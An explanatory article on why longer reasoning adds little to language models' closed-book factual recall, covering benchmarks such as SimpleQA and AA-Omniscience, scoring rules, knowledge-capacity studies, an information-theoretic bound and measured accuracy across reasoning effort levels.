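# Why factual recall gains little from longer reasoning in language models

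## What factual recall is and how it is measured

In research on language models, factual recall means stating a correct fact from training alone, without consulting a document or search engine. A typical test question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. The question comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues compiled at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

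Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps them a great deal on mathematics problems. The product of two large numbers follows from the numbers themselves, so each correct step brings the model closer to the answer. But no series of steps leads from the words "Frank Rosenblatt Award" and "2010" to the name of the recipient, Sugeno. A person can answer only by remembering the name from earlier reading or by guessing, so it is unclear what a language model could gain by thinking about the question for longer.

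A language model is a program that continues text. It computes each new token, which is a word or piece of a word, by running the text so far through a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights over an enormous body of text until it predicts the next token well. After training, the weights stay fixed, whatever a user types. Anything the model can state about the Rosenblatt Award without outside help must come from the weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters.

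Reasoning here means the tokens a model generates before its final answer, often hundreds or thousands of them. The model computes each token from the text before it, including its earlier reasoning. Generating these tokens takes computation. Test-time scaling is the usual name for using more computation on an answer after training, through longer reasoning or more attempts.

A model must answer a closed-book question from parametric knowledge alone. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closed-book tests from tests that give the model a document it must stay faithful to, and from tests that let it search the web. Skill at one kind of test need not carry over to another, so a model that summarizes a report well may still be poor at naming award winners from memory.

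### One fact or several

The Rosenblatt question is single-hop, meaning that one stored fact answers it. A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of factuality tests from Google, shows how to turn a single-hop question into a multi-hop one. "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse", so the model has to recall whom Ono married before it can recall his birthplace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) includes another example from FRAMES, a benchmark made up largely of multi-hop questions: "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

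Reasoning can help with a multi-hop question because the answer has to be worked out, so it matters which kind of question a benchmark contains. SimpleQA is mostly single-hop, but when Haas and colleagues ran a classifier over their 1,000-question version, it marked 7.3% of the questions as multi-step and 3.7% as needing reasoning. One of the multi-step questions is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which takes two birth dates and a subtraction. If reasoning raises the score on such a benchmark by a point or two, the entire gain could come from this minority of questions.

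### How researchers vary the length of reasoning

The most common control is an effort setting. OpenAI's levels range from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic has a similar parameter that governs how many tokens its Claude models use in a response. An effort level does not fix the number of tokens, and the same level can produce very different amounts in different models, so researchers who move a model from low to high have to count afterwards how much more it wrote.

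A thinking budget, by contrast, is a number of tokens. A code sample in Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation sets a budget of 10,000 for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Newer Claude models accept only an effort level and return an error if a developer tries to set a fixed budget, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that, within that level, the model determines whether to reason on each request and for how long. Zhao and colleagues, who ran their experiments between June 2025 and March 2026, used both kinds of control. They tested GPT-5 and several other models at low, medium and high effort, Google's Gemini 2.5 models with budgets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 with budgets of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

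Researchers can control the length of reasoning more directly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called budget forcing. A reasoning model emits a special marker between its reasoning and its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the researcher inserts the marker early, and the model answers with what it has so far. To prolong it, the researcher suppresses the marker and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In an example from the paper, a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there, but after "Wait" it recounts and gets three. Zhao and colleagues prolonged reasoning this way up to 12 times per question in models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

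A forced "Wait" is a doubtful substitute for reasoning that a model has learned to prolong. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the extra text barely changes the answer on most problems, and that models often repeat themselves or switch back and forth between answers. Models such as OpenAI's o1 instead learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Flat accuracy as more "Waits" are added is therefore weaker evidence about longer reasoning than flat accuracy across effort levels would be.

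Effort settings, budgets and "Wait" all lengthen a single chain of text. In repeated sampling, the researcher instead asks the model the same question many times and takes the most frequent answer. Zhao and colleagues did this with 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples. Each sample is independent, so an error in one doesn't affect the others, but no sample can build on another. For that reason, Muennighoff and colleagues expected a single long chain to make better use of extra computation.

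When an experiment varies the amount of reasoning, the starting level matters as well as the size of the increase. Switching reasoning on compares no reasoning with some, while going from low to high effort compares some with more. A gain from switching reasoning on is therefore no evidence that doubling it would help. The names of the settings can hide this difference. GPT-5 at "minimal" effort produces very few reasoning tokens or none, so comparing "minimal" with "low" effectively compares reasoning off with reasoning on, even though both are levels of the same effort setting. Giving the model a search tool is a different kind of change, because it alters what information the model has and the test is no longer closed-book.

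### Right, wrong and declined answers

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer. Wei and colleagues grade a response as correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it. They grade it as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge, and as not attempted if it leaves the answer out or incomplete without contradicting it. For example, they ask which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect. "I don't know" is not attempted, which is more commonly called an abstention. A second language model grades the responses. Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its grades and disagreed with two.

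How often a model abstains depends a good deal on its instructions. Zhao and colleagues asked most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, so they dropped the request for those two models. Comparing error counts between models given different instructions makes little sense. Comparing one model with itself at several reasoning lengths avoids this problem, provided the instructions stay the same.

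Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its accuracy is the share of all questions it got right, 40%. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and Zhao and colleagues define the hallucination ratio as the share of all questions the model got wrong, 30%. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models, calculates its hallucination rate differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the firm's paper on its own benchmark, divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, which in this example is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

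The two hallucination measures have different denominators, so they can diverge. The table starts from the example, then changes ten of the abstentions, first into right answers and then into wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio | Hallucination rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 30% | 50% | 47% |
| Ten abstentions become right answers | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 56% |
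| Ten abstentions become wrong answers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 67% | 44% |

In the middle row, the model answers ten more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate still rises because the number of questions it failed to get right falls from 60 to 50. The rate is an estimate of how readily a model guesses when it cannot produce the right answer. The ratio is needed to know how many false statements a user would see.

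The F-score in the last column combines two numbers: accuracy (40% at the starting point) and the share of attempted questions that the model got right (40 out of 70, or 57%). Wei and colleagues take their harmonic mean, an average that sits closer to the smaller of the two. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* abstentions, it simplifies to

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*),

which for the example gives 80/170, or 47%. The formula has a loophole, which Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with pointing out: a guess with an even chance of being right always pays. In fact the bar is lower than that. Turning one abstention into a guess adds 1 to the denominator whatever happens, and adds 2 to the numerator if the guess is right, so on average the guess raises the score whenever its chance of success exceeds half the current F-score. In the example, half the F-score is about 24%.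 If the model took ten of its abstentions and guessed with a 30% chance each time, it would on average gain three right answers and seven wrong ones, and its F-score would rise slightly, from 47.1% to 47.8%.

Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*p*, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 9, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. Jackson and colleagues set *p* = 1, which makes the threshold 50%, and scale the average to run from −100 to 100. The starting example would score 10. They also allow a fourth grade, "partially correct", for an answer such as 25 where the reference is 24.8. This grade scores 0 but counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, keeps these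 definitions and calls the penalized score the Net Score.

### Four closed-book benchmarks

SimpleQA and three later benchmarks use questions selected for difficulty, so a model that scores 40% on any of them may still be right nearly every time about capital cities. All four are also limited because they call for short answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports that a model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked directly, then get it wrong in a longer piece about his life.

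For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had one person write each question and a second person answer it independently. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and they kept it only if the two people's answers matched. The writers also looked at responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one model got it wrong. The resulting dataset has 4,326 questions, of which an estimated 3% are faulty.

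Haas and colleagues at Google found SimpleQA repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. To make SimpleQA Verified, they cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, balanced topics and answer types, and corrected or dropped questions on which sources conflict. They also removed questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content, and kept the harder question when they had a choice.

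FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, has 2,104 questions that reflect what many users want to know, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if five open-weight models all failed it closed-book, and three annotators then checked each remaining question. Every answer also had to appear in Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text. A wrong answer is therefore less likely to mean that the fact was missing from that text.

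AA-Omniscience emphasizes professional knowledge, with 42 topics in six domains that include law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to write the questions from authoritative sources and filter out easy or ambiguous ones. The original set had 6,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 because the firm removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

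## How a model stores facts, and why reasoning cannot add a missing one

A model stores facts in the same weights it uses to predict all text, rather than in a separate list. When a training sentence names Michio Sugeno as the 2010 recipient of an award, the training procedure changes the weights slightly, so that his name becomes a more probable continuation of the words before it. Training on later text changes the same weights again and can weaken this effect. A fact that appears in thousands of sentences is reinforced thousands of times, but one that appears only twice may change the weights too little for the model to recall it.

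### How much fits in the weights

Researchers rarely know how often a given fact appeared in the training text of a model trained on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 and worked for Meta. The researchers used sentence templates to turn these details into short biographies, then trained models of many sizes from scratch on the biographies of up to 20 million people.

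Allen-Zhu and Li drew the attributes at random, so they could count the information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A birth date has 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years, which gives 67,200 combinations, or about 16 bits. The working city adds no bits because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. The six attributes total about 47 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li used a trained model's accuracy on the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits the model must store, then divided that by its number of parameters.

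The answer was about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of model shapes and sizes. At that rate an invented person costs roughly two dozen parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Others put the figure higher. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. (This is Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.)

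Models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. An exposure is one statement of the fact, in any wording, so a single pass through a large body of web text may include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and very few to the winner of a specialist award. With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk text, with nothing useful to learn, for every useful token, models given 100 exposures stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Marking the start of the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia article, cut the twentyfold loss to twofold.

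These experiments suggest why a model can have the capacity to store all of Wikipedia and still fail on FACTS Parametric, where every answer appears in Wikipedia. Lack of capacity is rarely why a model misses a particular fact. A real model also has to learn grammar, code and a lot of worthless text, and a fact stated a few times competes with all of it.

### How one forward pass retrieves a fact

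A model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run of the text through its layers. It first turns each token in the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "Award" can take in information from the preceding words "Frank Rosenblatt". A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Earlier research that Li summarizes treats these networks as key-value memories, where a pattern in the vector is the key and the associated information the network adds is the value.

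A model seems to retrieve a fact about a named subject roughly as follows. In the earlier layers, the vector at the end of the subject's name accumulates associations with that subject, such as a field, some dates and some people. Meanwhile, the rest of the question, here "who received" and "2010", shapes the vector at the last position, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, attention at the last position retrieves an association from the subject's vector that fits the rest of the question. The final layer converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. If "Michio" gets a high enough probability, the model has recalled the recipient.

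Attention layers can store facts as well as retrieve them from feed-forward networks. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward networks, their models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Storage is also dense. Rounding every weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At this density, individual facts are unlikely to have separate locations in the weights.

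Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a model of what the packing does to retrieval. Suppose each fact corresponds to a direction in a space that has fewer dimensions than there are facts. The directions then have to overlap, and reading out one fact also picks up a little of the others:

readout = signal from the fact itself + interference from all the other facts.

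With *N* dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so facts interfere with each other less in a larger model. Repeating a fact in training strengthens its signal. The model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference, so recall fails first for rare facts in small models. Smith and colleagues use this account to motivate the curve they fit to their data, but acknowledge that other accounts could produce the same curve.

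A forward pass has the same number of layers whether the question is about Paris or an obscure award, so a model cannot process the harder name for longer within a single pass. Reasoning adds more passes, each with more text as input, but all of them use the same weights.

### Rare facts, small models and benchmark scores

To test their account on ordinary models, Smith and colleagues asked 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ran from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had its details right, and a language model judged its relevance. For 16 models with known sizes, quality on a scale from 0 to 1 followed

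quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a topic with a million works, the formula gives 0.25 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For the topic with 32 works it gives 0.04 and 0.35. Size and topic together account for 60% of the variation in quality. The number of works is only a stand-in for how often the training text covered a topic, and nobody varied that frequency by experiment, so the fit shows an association.

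The references support the same conclusion. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled less-cited work. The smallest models often had almost nothing to retrieve and filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years attached.

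Models recall some facts about famous subjects less reliably than others. Li asked models for the names of institutions and places and for the years they were founded or opened. Among subjects with pages in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the year only 47% of the time. For subjects with pages in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that text about a famous bridge repeats its name thousands of times but seldom mentions the year it opened. On this view, a model needs exposure to each fact separately, however well known the subject.

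On AA-Omniscience, too, Jackson and colleagues report a "clear positive association" between accuracy and parameter count. They give no correlation coefficient, and they could include only open-weight models because most other developers keep their models' sizes secret. Size had much less effect on the penalized score, which depends on how often a model guesses. According to their announcement of the benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B scored above larger versions of Kimi K2 because it gave fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 first on the current version, with 68% accuracy, but the model's size is not public.

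Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models on them, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The 91% is somewhat inflated by how Li selected the questions. Li sorted them into tiers using six reference models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But on SimpleQA, which had no such filter, the logarithm of model size still accounted for 90% of the variation across the ten models for which Li had official scores.

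Two forum writers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran an earlier version of Li's analysis and harshly criticized much of it. They flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that an undocumented scoring choice had inflated Li's size estimates for closed models. With their corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Size still accounted for between 78% and 92% of the variation in recall, depending on the method. Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and 89 faulty questions, and now puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a very wide margin of error. Size therefore predicts recall well, but estimating a particular model's size from its recall is unreliable.

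How much a model knows seems to depend mostly on how many weights it has, and much less on how many it uses per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so the model's total size can be many times its active size. Li found that among 41 such models, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active size for only 41%. In a controlled test by Allen-Zhu and Li, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity to store knowledge was lower by a factor of only 1.3.

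Developers have learned to make small models reason far better, but apparently not to make them recall more obscure facts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points a month. On Li's questions, 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 gained only 0.13 points a month at a given size, too small to distinguish from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence tried hard to refute this finding and could not.

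### The information ceiling

All of this concerns what training stores in the weights. Zhao and colleagues use a theorem from information theory to determine what any amount of later computation can get out of them.

A question is about an arbitrary fact if it has a finite list of candidate answers, each equally likely to be right, and its answer reveals nothing about the answers to other such questions. Birthdays come close, since there are 365 candidates (leaving out February 29), and neither a stranger's name nor other people's birthdays help much in choosing among them.

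Their definition of reasoning is as broad as possible. It covers any compute-only method, meaning a procedure that sends a fixed model a series of queries and then computes a final answer from the transcript. Each query may depend on the original question and on everything the model has returned so far. One long chain of reasoning fits this definition, as do a majority vote over 15 samples, a string of forced "Waits", and a program that reads the probability the model gives to each candidate. The definition rules out changing the weights and consulting anything outside the model, such as a search engine.

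Now let *A* be the true answer, *M* the trained model, *T* the transcript and *R* the final answer. They form a chain:

*A* → *M* → *T* → *R*

The true birthday influences the training text, which influences the model. The model produces the transcript, and the transcript determines the final answer. These form a chain, in which each item affects later ones only through the next. The procedure chooses each query using only the question and the transcript so far, and each response depends only on the query and the weights. For a given model, the transcript would therefore have the same probability whichever birthday was the true one.

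The mutual information between two quantities, written *I*, is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. A birthday among 365 equally likely dates carries log₂ 365 = 8.5 bits of uncertainty, and learning the month removes about 3.6 of them. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds that information about the start of a chain can only shrink or stay the same from one link to the next. For a question *c*, that gives

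*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*).

The final answer cannot carry more information about the birthday than the weights do. This limit does not depend on the number of queries, so it is the same for ten reasoning tokens as for ten million.

### What the ceiling means for a birthday

A second standard result, Fano's inequality, converts bits into a minimum error rate. If there are *m* equally likely candidates and the weights hold *I* bits about the answer, then

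probability of error ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*.

Failing to answer counts as an error. If the model has stored nothing about a birthday, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/8.5, or 88%. If it has stored 3 bits, the error rate is at least 1 − 4/8.5, or 53%.

These are minimum error rates, and the real rate can be far higher. A model that has stored nothing can only guess, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time. The bound is lower because its proof allows one full bit for uncertainty about whether the final answer is right, but a blind guess is almost certainly wrong, so it leaves hardly any such uncertainty.

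The error rate also depends on the form of the stored information. Three bits might narrow the 365 dates evenly to about 46, so that the best guess fails 98% of the time. The same 3 bits might instead put a 47% chance on one date and spread the remainder over all the others, so that the best guess fails 53% of the time, the lowest rate the bound allows. The table compares the bound with even narrowing.

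| Bits stored about the birthday | Fano bound on error | Dates left if the bits narrow the list evenly | Error of the best guess among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 365 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 53% | 45.6 | 98% |
| 6 | 18% | 5.7 | 82% |

The bound also limits how many answers can be right when a model declines some questions. If accuracy cannot exceed (*I* + 1)/log₂ *m*, any answers beyond that share must be wrong. For birthdays about which the model has stored nothing, the limit is 12%. A model that used to answer 20% of such questions and now answers 80% must get at least 68% of all the questions wrong, and in practice almost the full 80%. The bound does not imply that a model will answer more often as it reasons for longer, which Zhao and colleagues explicitly describe as an observation about particular models.

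### Where the argument is weaker

Real answers are seldom equally likely, so Zhao and colleagues replace the uncertainty of a uniform list with the actual uncertainty of the answer. If one of 365 candidates has a 50% chance of being right and the others share the rest equally, the bound on the error rate of a model with no further information drops to 50%, which the model can reach by always naming the most likely candidate. Because a model can often answer such questions correctly by guessing, its accuracy on them is weak evidence of what it remembers.

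The assumption that facts are independent of one another is a more serious problem, and Zhao and colleagues do not relax it. The ceiling does not depend on it, because the chain from truth to model to answer holds whether or not facts are related. But they need independence to claim that the weights hold zero bits about any fact the training text never stated. That claim is often false for real facts. Even in Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies, a model that has learned Anya Forger's employer and the location of its headquarters has enough information to work out her working city, even if the training text never stated it. A model whose training text never mentioned the 2010 Rosenblatt Award may still store information about the field the award honors and who was prominent in it, which makes Sugeno a better guess than a random name.

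Li concedes that inference can help somewhat even on questions designed to resist it. A founding year might fall anywhere in a 500-year range, or about 9 bits, but anyone can rule out most of the years before 1500 without knowing the institution. Li also left out machine learning researchers because their field was too easy to guess. Related facts raise the maximum accuracy a model can reach, sometimes by a lot, and the model may need several steps of reasoning to use them. A fact's absence from the training text is therefore a weaker obstacle than the birthday example suggests, although related facts will usually leave many candidates for an exact date or an obscure name.

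A more serious limitation is that the theorem can't show when to stop a model reasoning. It caps the information in the final answer but doesn't determine how much of that information a short answer already uses. For example, two models could hold the same 8.5 bits about a birthday, and so have the same ceiling, but one might give the date at once while the other gets there only after 500 tokens of recalling the person's life. Their accuracy curves would look very different. When Zhao and colleagues switched GPT-5 from minimal reasoning to low effort, its accuracy on SimpleQA roughly doubled with no change to the weights, so its quick answers must have been well below the ceiling. The theorem is compatible with that jump, but also with a flat line or a slow climb over 100,000 tokens, so finding where the curve flattens requires measurement.

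### Missing information and unused information

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of question. A question is information-limited for a given model when the weights hold too little about the answer, so more reasoning can do little. It is compute-limited when the weights hold enough but the model has not yet extracted or used it, in which case more reasoning can help. Compute-limited questions include recall failures, where a model has encoded a fact, meaning it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one it was trained on, but does not produce it when asked. Search can stop a question from being information-limited by supplying new information for the model to reason about.

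Some of Li's results fit this division. Across 30 pairs of models with reasoning off and on, reasoning added 2.3 percentage points on average. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure tier, as one would expect if moderately obscure facts are often in the weights but hard to reach, and the most obscure ones are mostly absent. Results ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, and Li attributes most of the losses to models that declined more questions when reasoning was on.

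It is hard to tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to retrieve it. Researchers cannot read from a deployed model's weights how many bits it holds about Sugeno, so they infer this from its behavior. When reasoning did not improve the accuracy of two small Qwen models on SimpleQA, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the models might lack the information. That is plausible for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, given how closely recall follows model size. But a flat accuracy curve is not enough to confirm it, because accuracy would also stay flat if the facts were in the weights and the models were bad at retrieving them.

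A question can also require both recall and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as *A* = *f*(*c*, *K*), where *K* is the background knowledge a question requires and *f* is the reasoning that turns it into an answer. For the age gap between George Frederic Watts and Ellen Terry, *K* is their two birth dates and *f* is a subtraction. A model that has stored both dates may well need a few written steps to find and subtract them. If it has stored only Watts's date, it has to guess Terry's, even if it subtracts correctly.

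## How accuracy changes as reasoning gets longer

The information ceiling doesn't determine how much reasoning a model needs before its accuracy stops rising. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models at several reasoning lengths on 800 questions drawn at random from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric. They also ran six of the models with reasoning switched off, which gives the starting point for the curve of accuracy against reasoning length.

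### From no reasoning to a little

Zhao and colleagues compared reasoning off with a low reasoning setting. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ran at low effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had budgets of 256 and 1,024 tokens, while the two Qwen3 models reasoned for as long as they normally would. The table gives the results on SimpleQA. A question counts as answered, rightly or wrongly, unless the model abstained.

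| Model | Average reasoning tokens when on | Accuracy, off → on | Questions answered, off → on | Share of answers that were right, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 44.6% → 56.3% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0% → 22.1% | 97.4% → 62.7% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6% → 22.4% | 41.7% → 70.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 60.5% → 72.2% | 38% → 36% |
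| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8% → 3.3% | 80.9% → 33.3% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 4.0% → 3.4% | 52.6% → 36.5% | 8% → 9% |

GPT-5's accuracy more than doubled with fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for slightly longer and gained only 2.9 points. The Qwen3 models got about 4% of the questions right without reasoning and no more with it.

GPT-5 was told to answer only when sure, so some of its 21.3-point gain from reasoning could come from answering more often. With reasoning on, it answered 11.7 more questions per hundred. Without reasoning, 45% of its answers were right, and at that rate the extra answers would add 5.3 points, about a quarter of the gain. Even if every extra answer were right, that would leave 9.6 points of the gain unexplained.

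This estimate assumes that GPT-5 still answered the questions it had answered before. It may have declined some that it used to get wrong and answered others that it could already have got right. It declined 55.4% of the questions at minimal effort, so the totals alone can't rule out that much of the gain came from a change in which questions it answered.

Two other results make that unlikely. GPT-5 mini, whose prompt did not mention abstaining, answered nearly everything without reasoning. With reasoning on, it answered far fewer questions but still got 7.1 percentage points more right. GPT-5 shows the same pattern on AA-Omniscience. The accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues publish imply that it answered 90% of the questions at minimal effort and 85% at low effort, but its accuracy rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. Most of what GPT-5 gained from a little reasoning therefore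 seems to be better recall.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered many more SimpleQA questions with reasoning on, but the share of its answers that were right barely changed. Answering more often could therefore account for nearly all of its 9.8-point gain, and for all of Claude Sonnet 4's gain. On AA-Omniscience, both models answered fewer questions with reasoning on, and neither gained accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 22.4% to 22.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 26.5% to 25.1%.

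Several later models became more accurate on AA-Omniscience without answering more often. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 24.2% to 33.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 40.7% to 45.7%, and both declined more questions. A little reasoning helps many models recall facts, but the benefit ranges from nothing to a doubling of accuracy.

### Trivia and mathematics in the same model

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested the same models on factual recall and mathematics. The recall questions came from TriviaQA, which covers subjects such as history and entertainment, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries that can be answered from Wikipedia. The mathematics problems came from MATH and were at the level of school competitions. Ma and Hewitt switched reasoning off by forcing each model to leave its reasoning section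 empty.

| Model | TriviaQA, off → on | Natural Questions, off → on | MATH, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% | 25.9% → 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% | 71.6% → 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% | 65.5% → 64.9% |

Reasoning raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 15 points on TriviaQA and 55 on MATH. It eliminated just over a quarter of the model's failures on TriviaQA and about three quarters on MATH. The 15-point gain is still large for questions that mostly ask for a single fact, and the model's reasoning averaged only about 94 tokens.

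The contrast is less striking in the other two models. Olmo-3-7B-Think gained about 14 points on both TriviaQA and MATH, although this halved its failures on MATH and removed less than a quarter of those on TriviaQA. The smallest model gained almost nothing on either. A model can still work through a problem in its answer when its reasoning section is empty, which may be why the smallest model solved 65.5% of the MATH problems with reasoning supposedly off. If so, the MATH columns understate how much written steps help.

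TriviaQA is much easier than SimpleQA. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B scores 60.1% on TriviaQA and 3.5% on SimpleQA. A model of this size has probably stored many answers for TriviaQA that it can't produce immediately, but very few for SimpleQA, so reasoning can recover more answers on TriviaQA.

Ma and Hewitt also found that the models did not reason as well as they could on recall questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA by another 1.1 points and GPT-5.2's from 90.8% to 91.5%. On MATH, the same words slightly lowered the scores of all three open-weight models.

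### From low effort to high

Lengthening a model's reasoning has improved accuracy much less than turning reasoning on in the first place. Zhao and colleagues found that o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy on any of their benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose by less than 2 points when its reasoning was nearly three times as long.

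GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at about 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold, but its share of wrong answers rose by about 9 percentage points. By the F-score formula, these figures imply an accuracy of 43% or 44% at high effort, up from 41.4% at low effort. By this estimate, the first 477 tokens added 21 points of accuracy, and several thousand more added two or three.

The main exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SimpleQA, both gained over 6 points as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues attribute the early gain to the small budget, which often cut the reasoning off partway. When that happened, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to abstain. A larger budget let the model finish its reasoning, so the gain is more like that of going from no reasoning to some than of going from low effort to high.

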